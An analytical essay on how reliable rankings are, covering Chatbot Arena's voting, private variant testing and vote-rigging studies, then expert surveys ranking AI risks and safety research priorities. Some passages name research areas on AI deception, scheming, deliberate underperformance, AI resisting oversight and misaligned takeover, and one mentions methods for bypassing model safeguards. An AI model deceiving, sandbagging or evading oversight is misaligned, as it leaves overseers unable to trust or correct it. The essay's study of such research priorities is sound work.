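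Ranking models by public vote assumes, like Condorcet's rule for pairwise votes, that there is one true order to estimate. But if one model is better at programming and another is better at Russian, their order depends on what visitors ask, which changes over time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9 per cent in April 2023 to 43.5 per cent in January 2025. A model that Arena retired in 2023 keeps a rating based on the old mix of prompts. In the paper's simulation of votes on four models, the prompts shifted from one kind of task to another, and retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking.

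Ratings also contain sampling error. Suppose a new model collects 1,000 decided votes against equally good opponents whose ratings are known. Its win rate has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Near 50 per cent, each percentage point corresponds to about 7 rating points, so the rating has a standard error of about 11 points. After 10,000 votes, the standard error is about 3.5 points.

### What voters prefer

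A rating measures which answers Arena's visitors like, and they may like an answer partly for its length or layout. This matters little when they can easily check whether the answer is right, but it matters more as people ask models harder questions, whose answers are more difficult to check.

Suppose model X answers 80 per cent of hard questions correctly and model Y answers 70 per cent, independently of each other. Y's answers look better, so visitors choose Y 55 per cent of the time when they can't separate the two by correctness. If visitors can check every answer, they choose X in the 24 per cent of cases where only X is right and in 45 per cent of the 62 per cent where both are right or both are wrong. X therefore wins 52 per cent of the votes. If visitors can check the answers in only half of the cases, X's share falls to 48 per cent and Y, the less accurate model, gets most of the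 votes.

More votes would not correct this, because the voters share a bias toward Y's style. It is harder to establish whether this bias has reversed the order of any leading models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports one commentator's complaint that Claude 3.5, which he found among the best models for everyday use, ranked well below some small models with little knowledge of the world. This is one person's experience, and his needs may differ from those of the average visitor.

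Arena's users are also an unusual group. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes them as leaning towards software developers, and cites a released sample of 33,000 conversations that includes dozens of questions about Star Trek but none that mention Chaucer. The site also limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which excludes tasks such as summarising a long report, so the overall ranking is of little use to a company choosing a model for such work.

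Arena tries to reduce the effect of appearance with a statistical adjustment called style control. It adds terms to the Bradley–Terry formula for differences in length and in formatting, such as headings, lists and bold type. Each model's answers vary in length from prompt to prompt, so Arena can roughly estimate from the votes how much extra length helps when the models stay the same.

For example, suppose A leads B by 50 points, A's answers are typically 200 words longer, and all the votes together suggest that an extra 100 words is worth 15 points. Style control attributes 30 of the 50 points to length and leaves A with a lead of 20. The formula then predicts that A would win 53 per cent of votes, instead of 57, if their answers were the same length.

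Adjusting for length improves the ranking if visitors reward padding. But a longer answer may be better because it covers something the shorter one missed, and in that case style control removes credit that the model deserved. Style control also can't remove biases that it doesn't measure. An answer that flatters the visitor or confidently states a falsehood can be the same length as an honest one.

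### Rising standards

Voters' standards have also changed. Chen and colleagues found that people rejected both answers increasingly often, although the models had not changed. This is clearest in 14 pairs of models that were compared at least 50 times in both 2023 and 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in every pair, and from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall.

Harder prompts don't seem to explain the rise in "both are bad" votes, because their share also rose by 1.30 percentage points a month on easy English prompts from single-request conversations. For each month later that people arrived, their first recorded vote on a given pair of models was 1.25 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad". These newcomers had presumably got used to better models elsewhere. The data, which end in August 2024, don't include what else they had used and can't distinguish higher standards from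 closer reading.

Over the same period, the models on the site improved considerably. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model from August 2024 would score 78 per cent against an average one from May 2023. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4 per cent of all votes at the start and 20.6 per cent at the end, so a measure of AI progress based on visitors' satisfaction would have shown none.

The increase in ties did not change the order of the models, because people who chose a winner in 2024 chose the stronger model as often as before. The gaps between ratings are less reliable. If the stronger of two models always wins two thirds of the votes that pick a winner, but the share of such votes falls from 70 to 56 per cent and the rest count as half-wins, its lead shrinks from 83 points to 66. Someone comparing the two leads would wrongly conclude that the weaker model had been catching up.

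Arena could correct for the drift in "both are bad" votes fairly simply, by keeping some unchanged models in the vote as a reference and subtracting the monthly change in their results from every other model's. When Chen and colleagues tried this on 18 models, using only pairs that did not include the model in question, the average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

### Private tests and published winners

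Arena let some companies test several unreleased model variants under assumed names and publish only the score of the one they preferred. *The Leaderboard Illusion* collected random battles from the site and counted 27 such variants from Meta in March 2025, shortly before the company released its Llama 4 models. Meta had 16 more on Arena's leaderboard for models that handle images. The paper also counted ten variants from Google between January and March, and none from academic laboratories.

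The best of several scores is too high on average, even if every variant is equally good. If errors are normally distributed, a single score has a 93.3 per cent chance of being less than 1.5 standard errors too high. With ten variants, the chance that every score stays below that level is 0.933¹⁰, or about one half. The best of ten is therefore at least 1.5 standard errors too high about half the time, and its average excess is also about 1.5 standard errors.

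If each variant gets 1,000 votes and the standard error is 11 points, the average gain is about 17 points. Two variants would give a gain of about 6 points and 27 would give about 22, so most of the benefit comes from the first few. A rival that submits one model gets its true rating on average.

The researchers tried this on a small scale by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Given the published margins of error, identical copies would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The gap is therefore unsurprising, but it shows that ordinary noise was enough to move a model several places. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

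In practice variants differ, so part of the gain is real. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and each score has a standard error of 11. The best-scoring variant of ten will score about 35 points above the average variant, and about 27 of those points will come from real differences and 8 from luck. If Arena then discards the test votes and scores the model on new ones, the model will keep only the 27 points. The company has still found the variant that visitors like best, while a competitor without private tests has to guess.

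*The Leaderboard Illusion* also simulated the benefit, but its estimates are hard to reconcile. One is a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and another is a gain of about 50 from twenty. The researchers also couldn't see the scores of Meta's 27 variants, so their evidence shows that Meta had an advantage but not how large it was.

The version of Llama 4 that Arena's voters ranked was not the one that Meta released to the public, so people would have learned little from even a fair vote about the model they could use.

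Arena also showed some companies' models far more often than others. On its busiest day, a Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34 per cent of battles, compared with a maximum of 3.3 per cent for Reka, a much smaller company. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30 per cent. Appearing more often makes a model's rating more precise and gives the company more of the prompts on which visitors will judge its next model, but it does not in itself raise the model's expected rating.

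About 7 per cent of the Arena prompts from December 2024 came up again word for word in January 2025. The researchers trained three versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data and tested them on difficult prompts taken from the site. The version with no Arena data won 23.5 per cent of comparisons against a small Llama model, and the version with 70 per cent Arena data won 49.9 per cent. On MMLU, a test of exam questions, the version with 70 per cent Arena data scored slightly lower than the version with none, at 65.9 per cent against 66.5. An AI model judged the comparisons, so this isn't direct evidence about human votes, but it suggests that a company can rise on Arena without making its model better at other things.

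Many of the paper's researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that Arena showed their own model unusually rarely. They disclose this, and it is a reason to be careful with their interpretation, but much less reason to doubt their counts of variants and battles.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena thanked the researchers and promised improvements but rejected part of the criticism. It explained that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience, and that the biggest laboratories often have several of the best. This policy is reasonable for a free chatbot site but less suitable for measuring models, because new models and those with close rivals most need extra votes. This explanation also has no bearing on the private tests.

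Some rules have since become stricter or clearer. LMArena has publicly logged changes to its scoring method since September 2025. Under the rules of April 2026, Arena marks an unreleased model's score as preliminary. The company behind it must publicly commit to releasing the model within two weeks of the score and give Arena access for at least 30 days. These rules should make it harder to earn a rank with a model that nobody else can use, but companies can still gain an advantage by choosing among several variants beforehand.

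### How few votes change the top

Huang and colleagues searched a public set of 57,477 Arena votes for those whose removal would most change the ranking. Removing just two votes moved one version of OpenAI's GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of another version. In both votes, the version that moved up had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Removing three votes was enough to change which models were in the top five.

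Deleting two votes can change which model ranks first only if the leading models are practically level, in which case their order shouldn't matter. If a model wins 65 per cent of 4,000 votes against similar opponents, deleting two of its losses raises its rating by about a quarter of a point. Huang and colleagues also found that removing 17 of 109,892 professional basketball games changed the top team in a similar ranking, so this sensitivity to a few results isn't limited to chatbots or careless voters.

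The rankings from MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions with expert judges, were much more stable. Changing the leader took 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that the experts and the questions explain this. However, MT-bench compared only six models, which may have been further apart in quality. When AI models judged the answers instead of experts, changing the leader still took 40 of 2,400 votes, so expertise can't be the whole explanation.

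*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) compared several ways of changing the votes in an Arena set of the same size. Reversing three votes, removing five or adding nine was enough to change the leader. Huang and colleagues needed to remove only two, and the results probably differ because both studies used approximate searches, which can miss the smallest set of votes whose removal changes the leader.

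They also report more reassuring results for the rest of the table. Random changes hardly affected the order, and even after 30 reversals chosen to do the most damage, fewer than 1 per cent of all pairs of models had swapped places. Across their datasets, putting a lower model clearly ahead, with confidence intervals that no longer overlapped, took about 13 times as many changes as putting it ahead by any margin.

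Removing a whole model disrupted the rankings far more. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model and the 6.2 per cent of votes that involved it, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places. Arena does something similar when it retires a model, but it keeps the old votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena listed only 47 as retired.

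Studies that remove votes show how much a ranking depends on a few of them, but an outsider who wanted to cheat would have to add votes. Two groups simulated this on about 1.7 million real votes without affecting the live site. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), done with Arena's developers, estimated that moving a top-five model by one place would take between 163 and 3,125 dishonest votes. The largest number was for a model whose rating was well established because it already had 77,509 votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that hundreds of votes could be enough to improve a model's rank. In one simulation, rigged votes raised a model 15 places, whereas about 27,000 ordinary votes raised it only one.

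| Study | Change to the votes | Result | Votes changed | Votes in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Removed | New leader | 2 | 57,477 |
| Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversed | New leader | 3 | 57,477 |
| Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Removed | New leader | 5 | 57,477 |
| Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Added | New leader | 9 | 57,477 |
| *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* | Added | One place, within the top five | 163 to 3,125 | About 1.7 million |
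| Min and colleagues | Added | Higher rank | Hundreds | About 1.7 million |

Arena's developers knew of no attempt to manipulate the real leaderboard when the study they collaborated on came out. The site already had protection against bots, limits on how often one person could vote, and checks for suspicious voting patterns. It also discarded votes when an answer had revealed the model's name. The developers were adding logins and tests to confirm that a visitor was human.

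These defences raise the cost of cheating considerably, but according to the study they would not stop somebody with enough money to hire real people. They may also interfere with honest voting, because people who have to log in may ask different questions from anonymous visitors, or leave. The ranking would then reflect a different crowd.

Readers can partly protect themselves by ignoring small differences. Arena also publishes ranks based on confidence intervals, which should discourage people from treating a lead of two or three points as meaningful. Huang and colleagues found that removing a few votes sometimes changed these ranks too, so that a model was no longer the sole leader.

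### When a leaderboard settles a forecast

Small differences in rating matter to forecasters when a question depends on who comes first, as in Polymarket's contract on which company will top Arena at the end of 2026. If the best model's true lead is 5 points and each of the top two ratings has a standard error of 5, the second-best model will be ahead about 24 per cent of the time, and a trader who knew which model visitors preferred would still lose that often.

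The contract also gives traders a financial reason to interfere with the vote. None of the manipulation studies shows that anyone has done so, but their estimates suggest that the closer the contest, the fewer votes it would take to change the result. A correct bet also pays well in a close contest, because the price is then furthest from certainty.

The same votes can determine whether a published forecast is graded as correct. The State of AI Report, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, makes predictions for the coming year and later grades them. In 2025 it predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard, such as LMArena. Using an Arena ranking to grade this forecast is more objective than asking the report's writers whether China has caught up, but any bias in the visitors' preferences and chance variation in the votes can affect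 the grade.

The wording also leaves the choice of board open, because Arena runs separate boards for text, images and programming, and other organisations run their own. If five boards each had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly showing a Chinese lead, and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would do so would be 41 per cent. Naming one board and one date in advance would reduce that to 10 per cent.

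## Rankings of AI risks and safety research priorities

The leading models on Chatbot Arena each collect thousands of votes, whereas the top area in IAPS's ranking of AI safety research had three ratings for importance and four for tractability. Such a ranking also cannot be checked against an outcome, so its reliability depends heavily on who gave the ratings and how the organisers combined them.

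### Four attempts to set priorities

IAPS invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written papers that exemplified the areas on its list, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. Each chose the categories that matched their expertise, then rated areas within them from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. The importance rating was how strongly they agreed that solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability rating was how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. IAPS multiplied each area's two mean ratings to get a "promise" score of up to 25.

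| Rank | Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for abilities useful in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
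| 4 | Monitoring AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Testing hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Finding abilities that ordinary tests miss | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger exercise, which ranked risks instead of research. In a three-round Delphi procedure, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 risks. The researchers recruited them from their own database, through referrals and through a self-nomination form. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years to 2030. Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics (races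 between developers or states), and weapons and cyberattacks all had a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5. Power centralisation followed with 3.47 and false information with 3.44.

The experts' mean probability of catastrophic harm (for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the study, says in its first takeaway that these risks "carry" that probability. The paper itself more carefully describes the figures as averages of what the panel believed, and acknowledges that the panellists were not forecasters with a record of accuracy.

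Before the Summit on Existential Security, the organisers asked attendees when they expected AGI and whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various problems. In the 59 published responses, takeover by humans using AI, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state, averaged +0.78 on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Takeover by misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals people didn't intend, averaged −0.14. Attendees could also choose up to three of 14 fields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy were popular choices, while technical safety research came tenth, chosen by 15 per cent.

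The Singapore Consensus does not score research priorities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference with over 100 participants from 11 countries. It combines proposals from the International AI Safety Report and other published agendas, and was revised after several rounds of comments on a draft. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) updated it after a second meeting, with participants from 13 countries. The update gives particular priority to misuse, the safety of models that anyone can download, and AI that resists oversight.

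This procedure works well for producing a document that a hundred people can accept. But readers can't tell from the published list whether a topic was included because many participants thought it urgent or because nobody objected to it. The organisers report a high level of agreement among experts, and readers could have checked this if participants had voted on each priority.

### Where the lists agree

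Dangerous capabilities are near the top of three of the lists. IAPS's respondents favoured tests for them, Saeri and colleagues' panel rated them among the most severe risks, and the Singapore participants called for harder tests of hacking ability and studies of how much AI helps would-be attackers. AI agents are also prominent in the IAPS ranking and the 2026 Singapore document, which has a companion report on managing the risks of agents.

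The clearest apparent disagreement is about concentration of power. Human takeover, a form of it, ranked first among the summit's risk categories, and concentration of power ranked fourth in Saeri and colleagues' severity ranking. None of the seven headings in the Singapore document's summary for policymakers is about it. The IAPS list included methods for mitigating it, but IAPS left the area out of the ranking because at most two people rated it on importance or tractability. Readers who saw only the published ranking might conclude that specialists didn't care about the problem.

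Some of the other differences come from the questions. IAPS and the Singapore organisers restricted their lists to technical research, so advocacy could not have come first in either. The summit asked about changes to current spending, so someone who thought misaligned AI was the greatest danger could sensibly have answered "less" if they believed work on it already received its fair share. A critic of the survey pointed out that some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget while others voted to expand everything, in which case the averages combine answers to two different questions.

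The exercises also share people and source material. At least ten experts whom Saeri and colleagues name as authors or thank for taking part also contributed to the 2026 Singapore document, including Stephen Casper, one of its three lead writers. An IAPS employee also contributed to the Singapore document. The overlap with the IAPS survey and the summit is unknown because their published results don't identify respondents.

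The shared source material probably matters more than the ten people. IAPS built its list of areas largely from a 2024 review by Anwar and colleagues, with help from another by Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues. The 2025 Singapore document also drew on work by Anwar and by Reuel, as well as work by Slattery, whose classification supplied the 24 risks in the MIT study. IAPS then recommended the Singapore document to funders as a further source on priorities. Lists that start from the same reviews tend to include the same topics and omit the same ones. IAPS's respondents suggested 16 research directions missing from its list, none of which could appear in the ranking.

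### What three or four raters can establish

Six of the top ten areas in the IAPS ranking had only three or four raters on each question. If one of the three people who rated tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities had given one point less for both importance and tractability, the means would have been 4.33 and 4.00, the promise score would have been 17.33, and the area would have fallen from 2nd place to 14th. The same change by one of the 16 people who rated the sixth-placed area would have moved it only to 9th.

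The standard error gives a similar picture. In the areas where raters agreed best, the variance of their ratings was a little under 0.5. If it was 0.5 for tests of hacking ability, each mean from four raters has a standard error of about 0.35. When two such means are multiplied, their product has a standard error of roughly

√((4.25 × 0.35)² + (4.50 × 0.35)²) ≈ 2.2

if the errors in the two means are unrelated. A score 2.2 points lower would have put the area 16th instead of 5th.

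Small samples also tend to produce extreme averages by chance. Eight of the 76 ranked areas had only three importance ratings, and all eight came in the top 12 or the bottom nine, though some may deserve those positions.

Raters chose whole categories to rate, so much the same people often rated all the areas within a category. IAPS concludes that theoretical research came near the bottom and cites three areas of deep-learning theory as examples, but each had three raters, probably the same three. IAPS also treats the high ranks of all the multi-agent areas, which concern AI systems that interact with one another, as a sign of growing concern. Each of those areas had six or seven raters for importance, presumably also much the same people, so one generous group could have raised the ranks of the whole category.

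Specialists may also overrate their own fields, and IAPS couldn't check for this because the survey was anonymous. People who claimed expertise in the theory areas gave two of them an average importance of only 2 out of 5, which suggests that specialists don't always rate their own fields highly. But to compare one group's ratings of biology tests with another group's ratings of interpretability, IAPS would still need to know whether one group rates more strictly. It could have checked by asking everyone to rate a few of the same areas.

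Saeri and colleagues had far more raters, but their top five are also too close to order. If individual severity scores had a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean of 100 scores would have a standard error of 0.05, which equals the gap between first and fifth place. The wording of the question had a larger effect on the ranking. Overreliance on AI came 20th by severity but eighth when the researchers asked everyone to name their top three concerns. People could then name risks outside their expertise, so the difference may partly reflect what they had recently heard about.

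### How the arithmetic can reverse a ranking

IAPS averaged each of the two ratings across people and then multiplied the averages. It could instead have multiplied each person's two ratings and averaged the products, which can rank the areas differently.

Suppose two raters give area X an importance of 5 and a tractability of 1, and two others give it an importance of 1 and a tractability of 5. All four raters give area Y an importance of 3 and a tractability of 2.

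| Area | Product of the means | Mean of the products |
|---|---|---|
| X | 3 × 3 = 9 | (5 + 5 + 5 + 5) / 4 = 5 |
| Y | 3 × 2 = 6 | 6 |

X wins under IAPS's method, although every rater's own scores make Y the better choice. Half of them think X is vital but hopeless, and the other half think it is easy but useless. The difference between the two methods is the covariance of the ratings:

mean of products = product of means + covariance

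For X, every rater is two points above the mean on one question and two points below it on the other, so the covariance is 2 × (−2) = −4, and 9 − 4 = 5.

The better method depends on why the raters disagree. If the true importance and tractability are both 3 and the four raters err independently, multiplying the means removes more of the error. If each rater has a coherent view of the area and one of the two views is correct, the product of 9 matches no rater's view. Dietrich and List's medians for a country's output have the same problem.

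IAPS published variances for some areas but not covariances, so readers can't recalculate the ranking, but they can work out how much it might change. Building AI systems whose safety can be formally verified ranked 45th, with a score of 13.06 from 12 raters who disagreed strongly. Given the variances, the mean of the raters' products must lie between about 10.5 and 15.6. If the other scores stayed the same, the area could rank anywhere from 24th to 61st.

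Multiplying the scores also gives tractability as much influence as importance, which suits a funder with $10 million and two years but not a government with far more money and time. Controlling access to model weights, the numbers that define a trained model, tied for third in importance among all the areas with a score of 4.75, but ranked 44th overall because its tractability score was 2.75. IAPS sensibly addresses this by publishing a separate list of areas that are important but hard. Two of the 15 areas on its main list average below 4 on tractability, although IAPS describes the list as containing only areas that average at least 4 on both questions.

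A different problem with Saeri and colleagues' severity scale is that it treats every step from 1 to 5 as equal. In terms of deaths, level 3 meant 1 to 99, level 4 meant up to a million, and level 5 meant more than a million. A risk that is certain to cause level 4 harm therefore gets the same average score as one with an even chance of level 3 or level 5. False information ranked above AI misalignment by average severity, but misalignment had the higher probability of catastrophe, at about 17 per cent against 13. The ranking by probability of catastrophe is more useful to someone whose main aim is to prevent the worst outcomes.

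### Votes on forums

Some rankings of AI safety work come from readers' votes. LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum run on the same software, which gives more weight to votes from users with more "karma", a score based on votes on their own posts and comments. Users can also cast a strong vote, which counts for more. On comments, they can vote separately on quality and on whether they agree, so they can upvote a good argument even if they reject its conclusion.

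Giving some people's votes more weight reduces the effective number of judgements. If one person's vote counts for 10 and ten other people's count for 1 each, the total weight is 20. If all their errors are independent and equally large, the weighted average is as accurate as one from 20² / (10² + 10 × 1²) = 3.6 equally weighted people. Such weighting improves accuracy only if the heavily weighted voter's judgement is much better than the others'. Karma is a poor measure of judgement, because writers can earn it by telling a community what it already believes.

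LessWrong's annual review is meant to correct for first impressions. Users nominate, review and vote on posts at least a year after most of them came out, when some of the excitement has faded and later work may have confirmed or undermined them. The review has used a form of quadratic voting, in which each extra vote for the same post takes more points than the last. If the total number of points is the square of the number of votes, ten votes for one post take 100 points, enough to give one vote to each of 100 posts. Voters can therefore show how strongly they feel about a post, but doing so leaves them fewer points for others. The delay should make the review a better guide than upvotes from a post's first week, though the voters still belong to the community whose favourites they are reviewing.

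The Effective Altruism Forum has let users vote in donation elections on how to divide a fund among charities, some of which work on AI safety. Because the fund is fixed, voters have to make trade-offs that upvoting doesn't require. But the result still reflects which users chose to vote and which charities they had heard of.

### Can experts pick research that works?

Most funders never find out whether a second panel would have made the same choices. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice tested this for its own paper selection by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees.

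*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees in the 2014 experiment disagreed about 43 of 166 papers, or 26 per cent. Random decisions with the same acceptance rate would have produced disagreement on about 38 per cent. Each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. The level of disagreement surprised many researchers, although the median forecast on SciCast, a science forecasting platform, had been about 30 per cent.

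*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second experiment, run in 2021, when the conference was more than five times as large. The committees disagreed about 203 of 882 papers, or 23 per cent, whereas random decisions would have produced 35 per cent disagreement. As in the first experiment, about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the process had been rerun.

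Agreement was worst at the top. Across all pairs of committees, one side chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but both sides chose only three of the same papers. Random choice would have produced an overlap of about one. The conference organisers considered more than scores, including whether a paper would interest a broad audience, so some disagreement was natural. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat the first few places in a research ranking as especially trustworthy. In about a third of cases, even co-authors disagreed on which of their joint papers was better.

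After correcting for some reviewers being habitually generous or harsh, Cortes and Lawrence also estimated that about half the remaining variation in review scores came from opinions peculiar to one reviewer. Two reviewers' scores for the same paper should therefore have a correlation of about 0.5. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average scores of two independent groups of three reviewers should have a correlation of 0.75, but the committees' averages had a correlation of only 0.55. The lower correlation may be because members of a committee influenced one another during discussion, which would make them agree more with each other than with the other committee. The committees may also have had different expertise.

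Cortes and Lawrence also compared review scores with citations seven years later, since committees can be consistent and still be wrong. Among 414 accepted papers the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the rejected papers they could trace, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Some of this difference is expected, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens the correlation. Citations are also a flawed measure of quality, because they partly reflect which topics are fashionable.

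Unlike reviewers of finished papers, funders usually have to judge proposals without seeing results. Si and colleagues' *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) tested how well judgements of research ideas match judgements of the completed work. They randomly assigned 43 expert researchers to carry out ideas written either by other experts or by a language model, and reviewers then scored the completed projects. The table gives the change from the original scores, as reported in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

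| Measure | AI-written ideas | Human-written ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The reviewers who scored the ideas before anyone had tried them overrated the AI-written ones as a group. They expected these to be more effective than the human-written ones, giving them an average score of 6.00 against 4.83. After the ideas were tried, the AI-written ones scored 4.13 and the human-written ones 4.78, although that difference could be chance.

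The stable average score for human ideas is limited evidence that the first scores were reliable. An average can stay the same while half the ideas turn out better than expected and half turn out worse, and a funder needs to know which ideas are better. The second set of scores also came from reviewers, so it is a better-informed opinion, not a measurement of the ideas' value.

In a stricter test, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen and colleagues, 2025) asked which of two competing ideas, such as two methods for bypassing a model's safeguards, had performed better on a set of benchmarks. For 45 difficult pairs in natural language processing, the researchers recruited 25 specialists and pooled five people's judgements on each pair. The groups spent over 45 minutes per prediction and were right on 49 per cent of the pairs, about the rate expected by chance.

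This is a bad result for expert judgement, but 45 pairs leave a lot of uncertainty. If each specialist were right 55 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, a majority of five would be right 59 per cent of the time and could easily score 49 per cent on 45 pairs by chance. The researchers had also picked difficult pairs. Experts might do much better when one idea is plainly bad, which would fit the evidence that they are better at spotting weak papers than strong ones.

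Benchmarks make this kind of test easy to repeat. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a large collection of idea pairs taken from public leaderboards. An organiser could use such pairs to identify specialists with good judgement before asking them about priorities. But much safety research has no leaderboard, and a method can outperform others on a benchmark without reducing any risk.

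None of these experiments asked experts to choose between whole research areas. Choosing between areas could be easier than choosing between projects, since good and bad luck on individual projects will partly cancel out across an area. It could also be harder, because an area's value depends on which dangers arise and on what researchers would have discovered anyway.

### Shared funders, careers and reading

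Shared sources of funding may have influenced specialists' opinions. Open Philanthropy had funded work or invited proposals in each of the four promising areas that IAPS describes in detail. It supported Epoch AI's work on forecasting capabilities and Redwood Research's work on controlling untrusted AI, which overlaps with monitoring agents. It also gave $25 million for tests of AI agents on realistic tasks and planned to spend $40 million on 21 areas of safety research, including whether models can hide dangerous behaviour. The investor Jaan Tallinn, another funder of Epoch AI, contributed to the 2026 Singapore document. Several people from the Future of Life Institute, which has funded Redwood, also contributed to it.

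These links are documented, but their effect on anyone's ratings is inferred. None of the four exercises published a comparison of ratings from people with and without a particular funder. IAPS also describes funding only for areas it chose to highlight, so its examples don't show that highly ranked areas received more money than the rest. Even if highly ranked areas did receive more, the funders might have followed the experts' advice instead of shaping it.

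Still, funding an area could raise its ranking in these surveys. A funder that backs an area creates jobs in it, and the people in those jobs publish papers, so surveys that recruit published researchers will include them. Many will sincerely think their area is important, since that is partly why they took the job. Researchers who need another grant also have a reason to favor their funder's priorities, though they gain little from doing so in an anonymous survey.

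Employers and training programmes may have similar effects. About half of the IAPS respondents who described themselves worked in universities, and most of the others worked in industry or non-profits. Only one gave government as their main affiliation. MATS, which trains new safety researchers, supported some of the work on models that deliberately underperform in tests, a topic in IAPS's sixth-ranked area. One summit attendee said that most safety fellowships act as internship programmes for the AI laboratories, and considered this fine but not enough. If so, many junior researchers will learn from the same few employers what counts as a good problem, but nobody has measured how far their priorities converge as a result.

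The evidence about shared reading is better for the summit's attendees. The organisers circulated memos by attendees and soon began to order them by attendees' votes. Memos arguing for more work on the dangers of AI that does what its owners want, such as concentration of power, got many votes. The same cause then did best in the survey. A critic called this an echo chamber, since the organisers had invited people with similar views and had recommended some of the memos themselves. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that disagreements about priorities were part of the reason for the survey. The published results don't include whether people read the memos before answering, which would settle much of this dispute.

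If the errors of the four exercises had a correlation of 0.5, the exercises would count as 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6 independent ones. That figure of 0.5 is only an illustration, and the real correlation is hard to estimate because the exercises asked different questions. Respondents could also agree because they are right. For example, specialists who have read different things might all worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks because such attacks are dangerous. To distinguish this from shared error, an organiser could ask respondents who funds them, where they trained and what they have recently read, then check whether people with little in common still agree.

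### Why publish an unreliable ranking?

The best defence of these surveys is that a funder has to choose something, and without a survey may simply follow the most visible laboratories. A survey at least opens the reasons for a choice to criticism. Anyone can see from IAPS's table that one area ranked second based on three people's answers, but they couldn't see this if a funder had consulted three advisers privately.

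Disagreements among raters can be more useful than the ranking itself. Ratings of verifiable AI systems had a variance of 2.6 for importance and 3.0 for tractability, on a five-point scale where the maximum is a little over 4. The 12 raters were therefore sharply split on importance, despite an average rating of 3.92. A funder could ask both sides what result would change their minds and fund that experiment first. In the summit survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. Much of the disagreement about spending may therefore come from different expectations about when human-level AI will arrive.

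IAPS dropped 29 of its 105 areas for lack of raters, including every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, as well as tests of whether AI can automate AI research. A year later, the 2026 Singapore document listed ways to measure that automation among its priorities. An area with no raters may be worthless, or it may be one that the organisers' contacts don't work on. Organisers could often find out which by inviting a few more people.

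The NeurIPS results suggest that funders should set a generous cutoff. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that accepting fewer papers would have made decisions noticeably more arbitrary, but accepting more would not have. A funder could use a ranking to remove the weakest proposals, then spread money across many of the rest or choose among them by lottery. Even removing the weakest entries from the IAPS list would require more raters, because several of the lowest places depend on the same few people.

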